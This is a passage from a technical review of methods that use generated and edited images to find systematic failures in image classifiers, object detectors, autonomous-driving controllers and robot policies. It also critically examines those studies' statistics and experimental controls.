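*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) applies combinatorial testing, an established method for testing software with many settings, to image prompts. Its tool, PromptAttack, fills a template with a viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. For minivans, these attributes had 18,720 possible combinations of values, and testing them all at 16 images each would have taken almost 300,000 images. The team instead required that, for any three of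 the five attributes, every combination of values appear at least once. This took 1,230 prompts and 19,680 images.

For example, five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car make 100 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones include every pair of values. But in the full five-attribute case, a failure may occur only with specific values of all five attributes, and any one full combination has only about a 7% chance of being among the 1,230 prompts.

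Naming the attributes in the prompt greatly improves coverage. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and another 40,000 from prompts that cycled through 100 combinations of colour, background and type. They then used CLIP to estimate which combination each image showed. With the explicit prompts, every combination made up more than 0.5% of the images, compared with 1% for an even spread. With the plain prompt, the upper confidence limit for the rarest combination's share was below 0.01%, roughly the limit expected if none of the 40,000 images showed it.

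One weakness they found appeared only when several attributes changed at once. The classifier ViT-B/16 still recognised minivans when a single attribute changed, but in 300 of 1,000 images of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, it mistook the minivan for a snowplow. LANCE changes one aspect of a caption at a time, so it could have missed this weakness.

On the same prompt, a VGG16 classifier mistook 25% of the generated images for snowplows, and a ConvNeXt-B mistook only 1%. On 16 web photographs that matched the prompt, VGG16 got eight wrong and ConvNeXt-B six, with 95% intervals for the error rates of about 25 to 75% and 15 to 65%. The confusion also occurs on real photographs, but the generated images were a poor guide to how often, and the two models' error rates were much closer on the real ones.

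PromptAttack ranks prompts by the median score of their images so that a few badly generated images don't dominate the ranking. But a weakness that affects a quarter of the images may barely move the median. And if most images for a prompt don't show a minivan at all, the prompt looks like a failure even though the classifier is right. Image quality matters less, since as few as five denoising steps worked well in a trial with planted errors, despite producing much worse-looking images. In the same trial, 16 images per prompt were enough for nearly the best results.

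Text prompts give poor control over an object's size and angle. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) therefore build each image in stages. They cut a car out of a photograph, recolour it with an edge-guided ControlNet, rotate it with a model that predicts new views, scale and place it, and generate a background around it. The process takes about 50 seconds per image when the background is generated.

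The failures occurred under very narrow conditions. The FCOS detector labelled a purple coupé on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 versions when the car's angle was −80 degrees, but recognised the car in all 16 at −70 degrees. A systematic search in steps of 20 degrees could easily miss such an error.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu et al., 2026) uses the failures from one round to choose the attributes for the next. One of its requirements is that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The method first replaces the vehicle in front, then uses a vision-language model to identify what distinguishes the failed images, and next varies only the vehicle's colour or only its type. Blue, green and teal vehicles consistently led to failures, and teal wasn't on the tester's original list. Among the vehicle types, trucks caused the most failures.

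SeFaR relies on each edit leaving the requirement's condition true. If the generator drew the truck 15 metres away, accelerating might be correct, and the apparent failure would come from the edit.

### Unusual objects on the road

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used random prompts but also controlled where each object appeared. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a text prompt names, so testers can't challenge it simply by showing it objects outside a fixed list of classes. The team tested four such detectors (Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, MDETR and OmDet) and a conventional one, Faster R-CNN.

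"Hybrid-concept" inpainting combines up to four random dictionary words into a prompt for a strange mixture, then generates it inside an oval where the original photograph had an object. "Single-concept" inpainting replaces an object on the road with one item from a ChatGPT list of things that are unusual on a street, mostly animals and household goods. The hybrid-concept method turned 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of small hazards on roads, into 3,539 usable images. The single-concept method produced 4,102 from the front-camera photographs of NuImages, a driving dataset. People removed the images in which no object had appeared.

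The wording of the detector's prompt had a large effect. The table gives the share of objects that Grounding DINO missed in LostAndFound scenes.

| Prompt given to the detector | Real objects missed | Inpainted hybrids missed |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 14% | 16% |
| "object . animal . person" | 7% | 16% |
| "object on the street" | 9% | 26% |
| "obstacle on the street" | 34% | 38% |
| "something on the street" | 44% | 54% |

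Some of the misses on inpainted objects may be scoring errors. A detection counted only if its box had an IoU above 0.5 with the original object's box, but a generated object may fill only part of that box. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.1, Grounding DINO's accuracy score for the prompt "object" rose from 0.66 to 0.81 on the hybrids, but only from 0.65 to 0.68 on the real objects.

Mütze and colleagues then looked at where the misses occurred. They made four versions of the hybrid dataset with different generator settings, and the misses occurred in the same scenes in all four, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. The correlations with misses on the real objects were weaker, between 0.44 and 0.61. Because the inpainted objects changed between versions while the scenes and positions stayed the same, the team suspected that position caused the misses.

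To check, Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of each selected scene, each with a random object at a random place on the road. The objects the detector missed formed clusters, which the team calls blind spots. In one scene, the detector had missed most objects at the original position but found nearly all of them in some other areas. The clusters remained in a NuImages scene when every object was a robot, and they moved when the scene, detector or prompt changed. The team concludes that an object's location matters more than its type.

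The robot test shows that location matters when the object type is constant, but it doesn't show how much type would matter at a constant location. A direct comparison would put clearly different objects at each of several positions. The random-location boxes for LostAndFound all measured 100 by 130 pixels. A box that size implies a small object just in front of the car but an enormous one near the horizon, so some of the effect of location could come from implausible size. The result is still useful for planning a search, because a tester who varies only the words in the prompt wouldn't discover a blind spot.

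The team also checked whether the detector was just reacting to signs of editing. With the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO detected 175 of 179 plain white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones, so a sharp, high-contrast edge is often enough to trigger a detection. It detected only one of 16 pasted patches of road and none of 21 areas where inpainting had left no object. Inpainting alone therefore doesn't usually trigger a detection, but a visible edge could hide a failure by making a generated object easier to detect than a real one.

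### Guidance from the detector's loss

Guidance during denoising uses the tested model while the image is still taking shape. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, do this in a system called AUTHENTICATION. A segmentation model separates a car, truck or drone from its background, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 or the larger Stable Diffusion XL repaints the background according to a prompt such as fog or glaring sun. At each denoising step, the program also shifts the noise in the direction that increases the detector's loss:

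e_new = e + α · (∂L/∂z_t) · (∂z_t/∂e)

Here e is the noise, z_t the partly denoised latent, L the detector's loss and α the size of the shift. The loss covers both the object's class and the position of its box. The object's own pixels are not repainted, so any new error must come from the background. Zarei and colleagues name only one detector, Faster R-CNN, as an example, so the results don't show whether the method works equally well on different detectors.

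They report that 6.58% of the generated images caused detection failures, but they don't give the total number of images. A table of image similarity covers 76 generated car images, and 5 out of 76 is 6.58%. If the percentage comes from those 76 images, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 2.2% to 14.7%.

But the same study evaluates captions for 81 car images with failures, which is more than the whole set of 76. If 6.58% refers to the larger collection those 81 came from, that collection would have had roughly 1,230 car images, and the interval would be about 5 to 8%. The match with 5 out of 76 therefore suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the percentage refers to the set of 76.

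The study also has no control group of images made with the same masks and prompts but without guidance. If ordinary inpainting also produced failures on 6% of images, the gradient contributed almost nothing. If guidance doubled the failure rate from 3.3% to 6.6%, a study would need nearly 700 images in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

Zarei and colleagues found that failures persisted after they changed the car's colour or turned the image into a short video. This suggests that the errors don't depend on one exact set of pixels. The video result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the generator uses the image that caused the failure as its first frame and is meant to keep later frames consistent with it.

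### HyNeA, one image at a time

With HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues adjust the generator for each test, using the tested model's answer to the finished image. The procedure for an image classifier is as follows:

1. Generate a starting image from random noise, for example of a pizza, and check that the classifier recognises it.
2. Attach a trainable branch, similar to ControlNet's, to the frozen generator. The branch receives the classifier's prediction as its control signal.
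3. Generate the image again with the branch active and run the classifier on it.
4. Compute a loss that is low when the image stays close to the starting image and the classifier chooses a specified wrong class.
5. Send the gradient of this loss back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and adjust the branch's weights.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. The next test gets a new branch.

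For a starting image A, a new image B, classifier scores y and a target class t, the loss is

L = ‖A − B‖ + [−y_t + log Σ_c exp(y_c)]

The first term measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the images. The bracketed expression shrinks as the classifier moves towards the target. With only two classes, the expression is about 3.05 when pizza scores 4 and the target scores 1, and 0.69 when the scores are equal.

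Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two evolutionary searches, Mimicry and GIFTbench, which try many candidates and keep the best without using gradients. Mimicry mixes the internal codes of a GAN, while GIFTbench, a benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, recombines and mutates the latents of a diffusion model. The tests covered ten ImageNet classes with three classifiers, ten facial attributes, and five object classes in driving scenes with the YOLOv8 detector. Each method produced ten test cases for every class it supported.

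| | HyNeA | GIFTbench | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 82–95% |
| Predictions changed, faces | 100% | 47% | 1% |
| Detections changed, driving | 100% | 72% | Not tested |
| Original label preserved, according to people (ImageNet) | 79% | 46% | 29% |
| Realism from 0 to 1, according to people (ImageNet) | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Seconds per test, ImageNet | 64–98 | 190–213 | 109–121 |
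| Seconds per test, faces | 221 | 1,217 | 52 |
| Seconds per test, driving | 113 | 175 | Not tested |

The first three rows count changes from the model's first prediction. Such a change is an error only if the image's correct label has not changed. Multiplying the two ImageNet percentages gives about 79 valid failures per 100 attempts for HyNeA, 46 for GIFTbench and 26 for Mimicry. HyNeA's advantage over GIFTbench on ImageNet therefore comes entirely from image quality.

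These estimates are rough because they come from 20 people who rated 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and four from GIFTbench, and the raters' agreement was only fair. GIFTbench supported only two of the ten classes, pizza and teddy bears, so the methods weren't compared on the same objects.

Nobody rated the faces or driving scenes. Weissl and colleagues say HyNeA can make a facial attribute appear or disappear. If it removes a person's glasses, a classifier is right to stop predicting glasses. Similarly, lower confidence in "car" in a driving scene might mean that the image contains less of a car. The 100% rates for these two tasks show control over the model's output, but finding out how many of the changes were errors would require checking the labels.

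HyNeA needed about six evaluations of YOLOv8 per driving test, compared with 232 for GIFTbench, but it was only about 1.5 times as fast. Each HyNeA round takes around 20 seconds because the gradient must pass through the whole denoising process, whereas a GIFTbench evaluation takes about 0.75 seconds. HyNeA's advantage is therefore much larger when the test budget is set in images rather than processor time.

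### Hit rate and failure rate

Directed search is meant to find more failures per image. HyNeA clearly does so compared with the two evolutionary searches, but the study didn't include random generation. Judging roughly from the driving times, the same generator could produce about 150 ordinary images at GIFTbench's speed in the 113 seconds that HyNeA needs for one test. If YOLOv8 failed on more than about 0.7% of those images, random generation would find at least as many failures in the same time. Directed search is worth using when failures are rarer than that, or when the tester needs a particular error, such as a missed pedestrian.

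The hit rate is the share of a search's attempts that end in a failure. It differs from the real-world failure rate, which depends on how often each condition occurs:

P(failure) = Σ_z P(z) · P(failure | z)

Suppose small orange minivans in snowy forests make up 0.1% of the minivans in a classifier's input, and it misclassifies 25% of these and 0.5% of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.001 × 0.25 + 0.999 × 0.005, or about 0.52%. On a test with equal numbers from both groups, its error rate would be 12.75%.

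With systematic combinations, a tester can correct for this if the real frequencies of the conditions are known and the generated images are representative of each condition. Gradient guidance makes this correction impossible because it selects images within a condition that are likely to cause failures. HyNeA's hit rate can't even rank the three ImageNet classifiers, since it was 100% for all of them. The average number of rounds is slightly more informative, at about 25 for two classifiers and 17 for the third, but the standard deviations were as large as the averages.

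A more serious objection is that the search may exploit artefacts of the generator. Neural networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mean nothing to a person but alter the prediction. HyNeA's loss rewards a changed prediction and penalises a changed image, as many adversarial attacks do. Weissl and colleagues argue that its changes stay meaningful because they pass through the generator. The changes were indeed large enough to show up clearly in measures of image structure. People also rated most of the ImageNet pictures as realistic, but these ratings can't rule out a pattern that people don't notice.

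Boreiko and colleagues take errors that occur mostly in one detector as evidence that the generator didn't cause them. This is reasonable for their search, which doesn't use gradients, although an artefact could still affect one detector more than another. The argument is much weaker for HyNeA and AUTHENTICATION, because a search that follows one model's gradients can produce an adversarial pattern that fools only that model. An error that other models don't share could therefore come from such a pattern.

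One way to avoid the problem is to search without rendering images. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) do this to find dangerous movements of another car. Rendering each scene as video takes about 1.4 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), so they replace the driving model's image processing with a small network that receives the true positions of road users. They train this network by distillation to imitate the output that the original image processing passes to the planner, then follow gradients through the network and planner together. Finding 50 scenes took around 30 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 4,300 for a search without gradients that rendered every candidate.

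This search found weaknesses specific to each model. Training on scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive, one of two models in the study, reduced its collision rate on a separate benchmark by 18.3 percentage points, while training on scenes aimed at the other model reduced it by 6.7 points. Artefacts of the video generator are unlikely to explain this, because the search never used the generator's images and the benchmark renders scenes by a different method. The search suits planning errors, and DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. The search can't find perception errors, because the substitute network takes no images as input.

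Testers who look for perception errors have to search through images, so they need other checks. They can generate a control group without guidance, have people confirm the labels, and see whether the failure persists after resizing or compression, or with a second generator. If it does, they can then test a description of the failure on new images generated without gradients. If those images don't fail more often than usual, the description may have missed the cause, or the search may have found an adversarial pattern. A photograph of the same scene would help distinguish between these explanations.

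## Closed-loop driving tests with generated appearance

Testers need a closed-loop test to find out whether a wrong steering angle changes where the car ends up. The generator must produce a new image after every command, often thousands of times in one run, so it has to be fast and keep its images consistent from one frame to the next.

### From a steering error to a lane departure

Suppose a car drives along a straight road at v = 10 m/s. Its wheelbase L, the distance between the front and rear axles, is 2.7 metres. Something in the images makes the controller steer δ = 0.5 degrees too far to the left, and nothing corrects the error. The car follows a circle with a radius of L / tan δ, about 309 metres, and after t seconds it has moved sideways by approximately

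y = v² · tan δ · t² / (2L)

With these numbers, y is about 0.16 t². A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of room on each side, so it would reach the line after roughly 2.4 seconds. At 20 m/s, the same bias would take it there in half the time.

The table assumes ten frames per second and an error of 0.5 degrees in every frame. The result is very different if the error changes sign.

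| Direction of the error | Average size of the error | Sideways movement after 2.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5° | 0.9 m |
| Random in each frame | 0.5° | Typically about 0.2 m |
| Left and right in turn | 0.5° | About 0.04 m |

A single-image test that reports the average size of the error can't distinguish these three controllers. It might not flag any of them, because an error of 0.5 degrees is a twentieth of the smallest difference that Zhang and colleagues counted in *DeepRoad*.

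A working controller also reacts when the car drifts. If it steers back by one degree for every metre from the lane centre, with enough damping to prevent weaving, the bias and the correction balance half a metre from the centre, and the car stays there. The perception error lasts for the whole drive but causes no failure. If parked vehicles left only 0.4 metres of room on that side, the same error would cause a collision.

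A car can also crash when its perception is working. DiffusionDrive, the driving model in Seyam and colleagues' search, had detected the other vehicle in nearly all of its collisions.

Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), describe an experiment in which the same lane-keeping architecture drove a simulated car and a small physical car. The distributions of steering angles were similar, but the cars' positions in the lane differed. Stocco concludes that testing the network alone isn't enough.

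Flicker between generated frames can make closed-loop test results misleading. If a diffusion model edits each frame separately, a wet streak may appear to the left of the lane in one frame and to the right in the next. The steering errors then partly cancel, and the test can miss a weakness that a real streak, which stays in place, would expose. Flicker can also create failures, as it may have done for the Autumn model in *DeepRoad*.

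### The simulator drives, the generator paints

Baresi and colleagues put a generator between a driving simulator's camera and the controller. Each step of a run works as follows:

1. The simulator renders the road as the car's camera would see it.
2. The generator translates the image into the chosen condition, such as night.
3. The semantic validator compares the road in the two images and passes the new one on if they match.
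4. The controller receives the new image and returns a steering command.
5. The simulator applies the command to its own car on its own road, and renders the next image.

In the notation used earlier, with G for the generator, the loop becomes

s_{k+1} = F(s_k, π(G(C(s_k, E))))

The simulator still computes the physics F and the state s, so it detects when the car leaves the road regardless of how the road looked to the controller. Baresi and colleagues chose this design because generators that learn physics from driving data have few crashes to learn from. Other developers use such generators anyway. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), for example, describes a simulator that generates camera views for the company's driving software in a closed loop.

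The diffusion models take about one to two seconds per image. At 10 m/s, a car would travel between 9 and 22 metres in that time, so the team made the simulator pause until the new image was ready. The delay therefore doesn't affect the driving, but it does make the runs longer. These are the times for DAVE-2 on runs of 2,000 steps:

| Source of the images | Time per generated image | Time per run |
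|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | | 15.7 min |
| Instruction editing | 0.89 s | 76.9 min |
| Inpainting | 1.25 s | 53.2 min |
| Inpainting with refinement | 2.17 s | 74.1 min |
| Distilled model | 0.012 s | 16.0 min |

Instruction editing is the fastest of the three diffusion methods per image, but its runs take the longest. The validator rejected about 48% of its images, so the model needed almost two attempts per frame.

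### One small network for each condition

The last row of the table comes from distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". Here the teachers are the diffusion models and the students are CycleGANs, GANs that translate images between two styles.

A CycleGAN has two generators. One turns a simulator image x into, for example, a night image G(x), and the other, H, turns night images back. Two discriminators judge whether the results look like real members of each set. Training also penalises the difference between the original and the image that returns from a round trip:

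‖H(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(H(y)) − y‖

where y is a night image from the teacher. If G straightened every bend, H could not restore the original road, so the penalty discourages changes to the layout. It doesn't rule them out, because H might recover the road from faint patterns that a person wouldn't notice.

Baresi and colleagues trained each student for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 2,000 pairs of simulator and diffusion images. They saved a version after every epoch and kept the one with the best Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. A student can get a good FID even if it shifts a lane marking, so the road check during the run is still necessary. If the check rejects a frame, a diffusion model can be rerun with different noise, but a CycleGAN student normally gives the same output for the same input, so the frame is harder to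 replace.

That predictability reduces flicker, because neighbouring frames from the simulator look much alike and a fixed network should translate them in much the same way. However, a student's mistakes also persist from frame to frame. If it repeatedly draws a faint false line beside the road, the error resembles the first row of the steering table instead of the second. Distillation makes a controller's real weaknesses easier to find, but it also makes the generator's artefacts more likely to push the car off the road.

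A student saves less computing time than one would expect from the 12 milliseconds, because it must first be trained. Training 36 students took more than 150 GPU hours, an average of over four hours each. Averaged over the three methods, a run with a student was about 52 minutes shorter than one with a diffusion model. A student therefore needs roughly five runs to make up for its training time, and in the main experiment each student was used with only four controllers. The greater benefits there were probably consistency and the option of reusing the students with other controllers.

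### The 108 runs

Training time also explains why Baresi and colleagues tested only a few of their candidate conditions. They count 52 candidates, although their table lists 51, and 24 of those are cities or countries. Testing all 52 with three methods would have meant training 156 students, which would have taken about 650 GPU hours at the same average.

The team generated 2,000 images per condition with each method and ranked the conditions by how much the images differed from the controllers' data, as measured by an autoencoder trained on that data. It split each method's ranking into three groups and picked three conditions per group, using only conditions that fell in the same group for all three methods. These were sunny, summer and afternoon from the most similar group; autumn, desert and winter from the middle group; and dust storm, forest and night from the least similar group. None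 of the nine was a city or country, so the driving results don't show whether a prompt such as "Paris" is a useful test.

Four lane-keeping controllers each drove once under every combination of nine conditions and three methods, for 108 runs. DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch are convolutional networks, and the fourth, newer controller is based on a vision transformer. A failure was a collision or a departure from the lane. The paper's results add up to 519 departures and 81 collisions, or 600 failures. Each cell in the three middle columns below covers 12 runs.

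| Method | Familiar conditions | Middle group | Unfamiliar conditions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |
| All | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 |

The simulator's own conditions led to 31 failures, so Baresi and colleagues write that their approach revealed "20 times more". The ratio of the two totals is 19.4, but the comparison is fair only if both totals come from the same number of runs, and the paper doesn't report how many runs produced the 31.

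The generated conditions caused about 5.6 failures per run. If the baseline used four simulator conditions for each controller, or 16 runs, it caused 1.9 failures per run, and the per-run ratio is about 3. With nine conditions per controller, or 36 runs, the ratio is about 6.5. It reaches 19.4 only with 108 baseline runs. The conference listing for Baresi and colleagues' paper marks its code and data as available, functional and reusable, so another team could probably recover the number of baseline runs.

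The locations of the failures are better evidence that the method finds problems the simulator's own conditions miss. The team divided the track into 40 sectors and counted those with at least one failure. Under the simulator's conditions, no controller failed in more than seven sectors. The Epoch controller failed in four sectors under those conditions, but in 35 under unfamiliar conditions generated by instruction editing. Most of those 35 sectors had no failures in the simulator's conditions. More baseline runs would probably have found failures in a few more sectors, but probably not in nearly as many as instruction editing did.

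The benefit also depends heavily on the controller and the method. Epoch with instruction editing had more failures than any other pairing, and its numbers match a chart in Stocco's slides that shows failures rising from the simulator to easy and then hard generated conditions. At the other extreme, DAVE-2 had four failures in nine runs with refined inpainting, compared with seven under the simulator's own conditions.

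Baresi and colleagues also trained the controllers for up to 50 more epochs on a mix of original and generated images, then tested them again under the simulator's own conditions. Misbehaviour fell by 35.2% on average, and by as much as 81.7% in fog. As with DILLEMA's retraining, familiarity with the generator's style can't explain the improvement, because the tests used ordinary simulator images, but the additional training could. To rule that out, the team would have had to train other controllers for equally long on the original data alone.

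### Why the least realistic method found the most failures

Instruction editing, the method with the lowest realism ratings, accounts for 411 of the 600 failures, or 69%. Baresi and colleagues suggest that its images cause more failures because they are less realistic and further from the training data.

Failures on unrealistic images are harder to trust, because controllers can fail on distorted images that show no new driving condition. According to Stocco's slides, filters such as false colours, JPEG artefacts and reduced saturation lowered a lane-keeping controller's success rate in the Udacity simulator by 34 to 76%. Instruction editing can change the colours of the whole image, including the road, whereas student models trained on plain inpainting learn to leave the road unchanged.

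The failure counts allow a rough comparison of the two explanations, distance from the training data and lack of realism. Instruction editing had an average autoencoder reconstruction error of 0.074 in the familiar conditions, close to the errors of plain inpainting (0.078) and refined inpainting (0.082) in the unfamiliar conditions. It led to 35 failures in those 12 runs, compared with 61 for plain inpainting and 50 for refined inpainting. The least realistic method therefore led to fewer failures at a similar distance from the training data, which suggests that distance is the more important cause.

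This comparison is inconclusive because it sets sunny images from one method against night images from another. An average over the whole image is also a poor guide to the road, the part of the image the controllers need most. The team took the realism ratings and reconstruction errors from diffusion images, but the controllers drove on images from the student models. Nobody has reported how realistic people found those images.

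A generated night scene is unlike the training data because it's dark, but also because a generator drew it. Failures under familiar conditions give some idea of the generator's effect. A controller trained on clear daytime roads should have little trouble with "sunny", "summer" or "afternoon", yet instruction editing caused 35 failures under these prompts. If the rendering caused as many in each of the other two groups, it would account for about 105 of the 411 failures. The true figure could be higher, since a dust storm changes an image much more than a sunny afternoon does. A better control would be to run the simulator's default images through a student trained to reproduce them unchanged, similar to the control LANCE used for single images.

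The pattern also depends on the type of controller. The three convolutional networks failed 472 times, 362 of them with instruction editing. The method made much less difference for the transformer, which failed 49 times with instruction editing, 46 with refined inpainting and 33 with plain inpainting, so testing it alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

With instruction editing, the transformer's steering became jerkier as the conditions became less familiar, reaching 3.4 times its normal level, while the convolutional networks steered more smoothly than usual. Baresi and colleagues attribute this difference to the networks' design. Convolutional networks rely on local features and transformers on the whole image, which may make transformers more sensitive to unfamiliar surroundings.

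A controller can steer smoothly and still fail. In the unfamiliar conditions, Epoch's steering jerk fell to 0.41 times its normal level, but its average distance from the lane centre more than doubled and it failed almost everywhere on the track. A network that no longer recognises the bends would behave this way, steering smoothly in roughly the same direction until the car leaves the road. A single-image test might record only a moderate error on each frame.

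### InterFuser and the red lights

The lane-keeping controllers needed to see little more than the road. For a harder task, Baresi and colleagues tested InterFuser, a city-driving system, in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser controls the steering, throttle and brake using three camera views and a LiDAR scan, which measures distances with laser pulses. It drove ten scenarios in one CARLA town, under the same nine generated conditions.

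| | Original images | Generated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 84.26% | 77.56% |
| Driving score | 84.26% | 69.70% |
| Red lights ignored | 0 | 25 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0 | 3 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0 | 0 |
| Stop signs ignored | 0 | 0 |

The 6.7-point fall in route completion is hard to interpret. Even with the original images, completion ranged from 13.2% to 98.5%, because other cars sometimes blocked a junction and left InterFuser stuck in a jam. A few unlucky jams could account for much of the fall.

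The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind the 25 red-light infractions, but the driving score suggests about 90. CARLA's usual rules multiply the completed share of the route by 0.7 for each red light ignored and by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle. If the 28 penalties were spread over 90 runs, one for each scenario and condition, the average score would be about 70.1, close to the reported 69.7. That would mean roughly one red-light infraction for every three or four runs. The baseline may have had only ten runs, one per scenario. At the same rate, and if runs are independent, ten runs would have no red-light infractions about 4% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though the baseline is small.

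It is harder to say whether InterFuser was at fault, because the generator may have changed the traffic lights. To prevent this, Baresi and colleagues used an inpainting mask that protected traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians as well as the road, and their validator checked each of these classes. But the mask applied to the diffusion model, and InterFuser drove on images from a distilled student, a CycleGAN that redraws the entire image. The CycleGAN was trained on many examples in which the lights stayed the same, but nothing forces it to copy a red lamp exactly, and in a 600 × 800 image a distant lamp may cover only a few pixels. The validator wouldn't detect it if the lamp turned grey or green.

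The kinds of failures fit this suspicion, but they also fit a real weakness in InterFuser. Its LiDAR data came unedited from the simulator and could still reveal a car ahead when the camera image was confusing. LiDAR can't show the colour of a traffic light, so InterFuser depends on the cameras for that. Red-light infractions would therefore probably outnumber collisions whether the student model had distorted the traffic lights in the images or InterFuser had trouble reading undistorted ones at night.

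A tester could settle this by looking at the frames from just before each infraction. If a person can still see that the light is red, InterFuser made a mistake, but if the lamp is grey or green, the test was invalid. The tester could also repeat the runs with the original pixels of each traffic light pasted over the student's version. Any remaining infractions would have a cause other than an altered lamp, although a lamp copied from a sunny scene may be unusually easy or hard to see in a dark one.

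The unedited LiDAR data also limit the test. Baresi and colleagues argue that the scan still agrees with the images because every object keeps its place. The geometry does agree, but airborne dust can also scatter laser light. InterFuser had a clean scan in the generated dust storm but might not in a real one, so the three collisions may understate the danger.

Distillation saved much more time here than in the lane-keeping tests. Translating the three views took 3.4 seconds with instruction editing, 8.4 with inpainting and 11.4 with refinement, but only 0.08 with a student. In a scenario without traffic or red lights, a run took 16.6 minutes with the original images, 19.9 minutes (20% longer) with a student, and almost eight hours with refined inpainting. If a student for CARLA also takes four or five hours to train, it makes up most or all of that time in a single run.

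### Simulators built from real recordings

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same division between physics and appearance but replaces the text-conditioned generator with Gaussian splatting. The tool rebuilds a recorded street's road layout and parked cars in CARLA. To render the camera images, it represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs in space and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded photographs. It can then quickly draw the scene from new positions, as a closed-loop test requires. The tool can't turn afternoon into night because it takes no prompt, but it does let testers compare a closed-loop test with the same drive in the real world.

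The team used a DAVE-2 network to drive a Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street in Munich at a constant 20 km/h. The street has three bends, no lane markings and parked cars that narrow the road. The same network then drove the reconstructed street three times with CARLA's ordinary images and three times with the splatted ones.

| | Real street | Splatted images | CARLA's own images |
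|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |

With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and crashed once, although the network could drive the real street without trouble. A tester using only CARLA's images would have reported three false failures. With only three runs per setting, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.1 for the difference between the two simulations, but all the CARLA runs failed early in the same scenario.

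With splatted images, the car didn't reproduce the real drive exactly, either. In 67% of the route samples, it was outside the corridor the researchers had defined around the real trajectories, and in those samples it was outside by about half a metre on average. It also steered more smoothly than on the real street. On a street with half a metre less room, the simulation might have reported a crash that the real car would have avoided. Jannussi and colleagues call the results preliminary and say only that splatting brings the behaviour closer to reality than standard rendering does.

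In Munich the network failed on simulator images and coped with real ones. Baresi and colleagues' lane-keeping controllers, trained in a simulator, did worse when a diffusion model changed the simulator's images. In both cases the controllers failed more often on unfamiliar images, which alone doesn't show which images are closer to a real road. Stocco reports that end-to-end networks such as DAVE-2 tend to look worse in simulation than on the road, while modular systems, which handle perception and planning in separate parts, tend to look better.

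Running a driving model on real and rendered images of the same scenes shows how much the renderer itself affects the model. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents another simulator based on splatting, makes this comparison with the driving model UniAD. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres with real images, 0.82 with the new simulator and between 0.94 and 1.15 with three others. Because the scenes were the same, the rendering caused the additional error of up to 0.39 metres. The comparison was open-loop, meaning the planned path did not affect the next image, and the differences could grow or shrink once the model was driving.

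Researchers have also begun to combine reconstruction with diffusion. *SymDrive* (2025) uses a single diffusion model to improve the rendering of a reconstructed scene from new viewpoints and to make edited traffic blend in. It notes that purely generative methods are often inconsistent over time and require a lot of computation. Speed is less of an obstacle for distilled models. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one that runs at more than 80 frames per second in CARLA, with a driving network that issues ten commands per second. That model is meant to help the network see in fog and glare, but a model that searches for failures could also be placed between the camera and the controller.

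A tester could use such a combination to separate the effect of a condition from the effect of the renderer. The controller would drive the Munich street in reality, in the splatted reconstruction, and in the same reconstruction edited to show night. If it failed only in the edited version, the ordinary rendering could not be the cause. The cause could still be either the darkness or the way the generator drew it, and the tester could distinguish the two only by having the controller drive the real street after sunset.

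## Predicting robot failures from edited camera images

Comparing a generated condition with the real one is easier for a robot arm than for a car, because a laboratory can change a lamp or a tabletop and repeat the same task twenty times. Majumdar and colleagues did this to test RoboART, their system for predictive red teaming ("red teaming" means looking for a system's weaknesses as an opponent would). The tester starts with a policy (a controller) whose success rate under ordinary conditions is known. RoboART is meant to rank other conditions by how much they harm the policy's performance, and to predict its success rate in each, without running the robot under those conditions.

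A ranking is enough to decide where to collect more training data, but deciding where the robot can safely work also requires the success rates, because the robot may fail too often even under the least harmful condition.

### From unfamiliar images to a success rate

RoboART assumes that a policy's failures become more common as its camera images become less like its training images. It works in five steps:

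1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and edit them by written instruction, for example to add a person beside the table. A vision-language model discards bad edits.
2. Run the policy's own network on each edited image and record its embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes on the way to choosing a motion.
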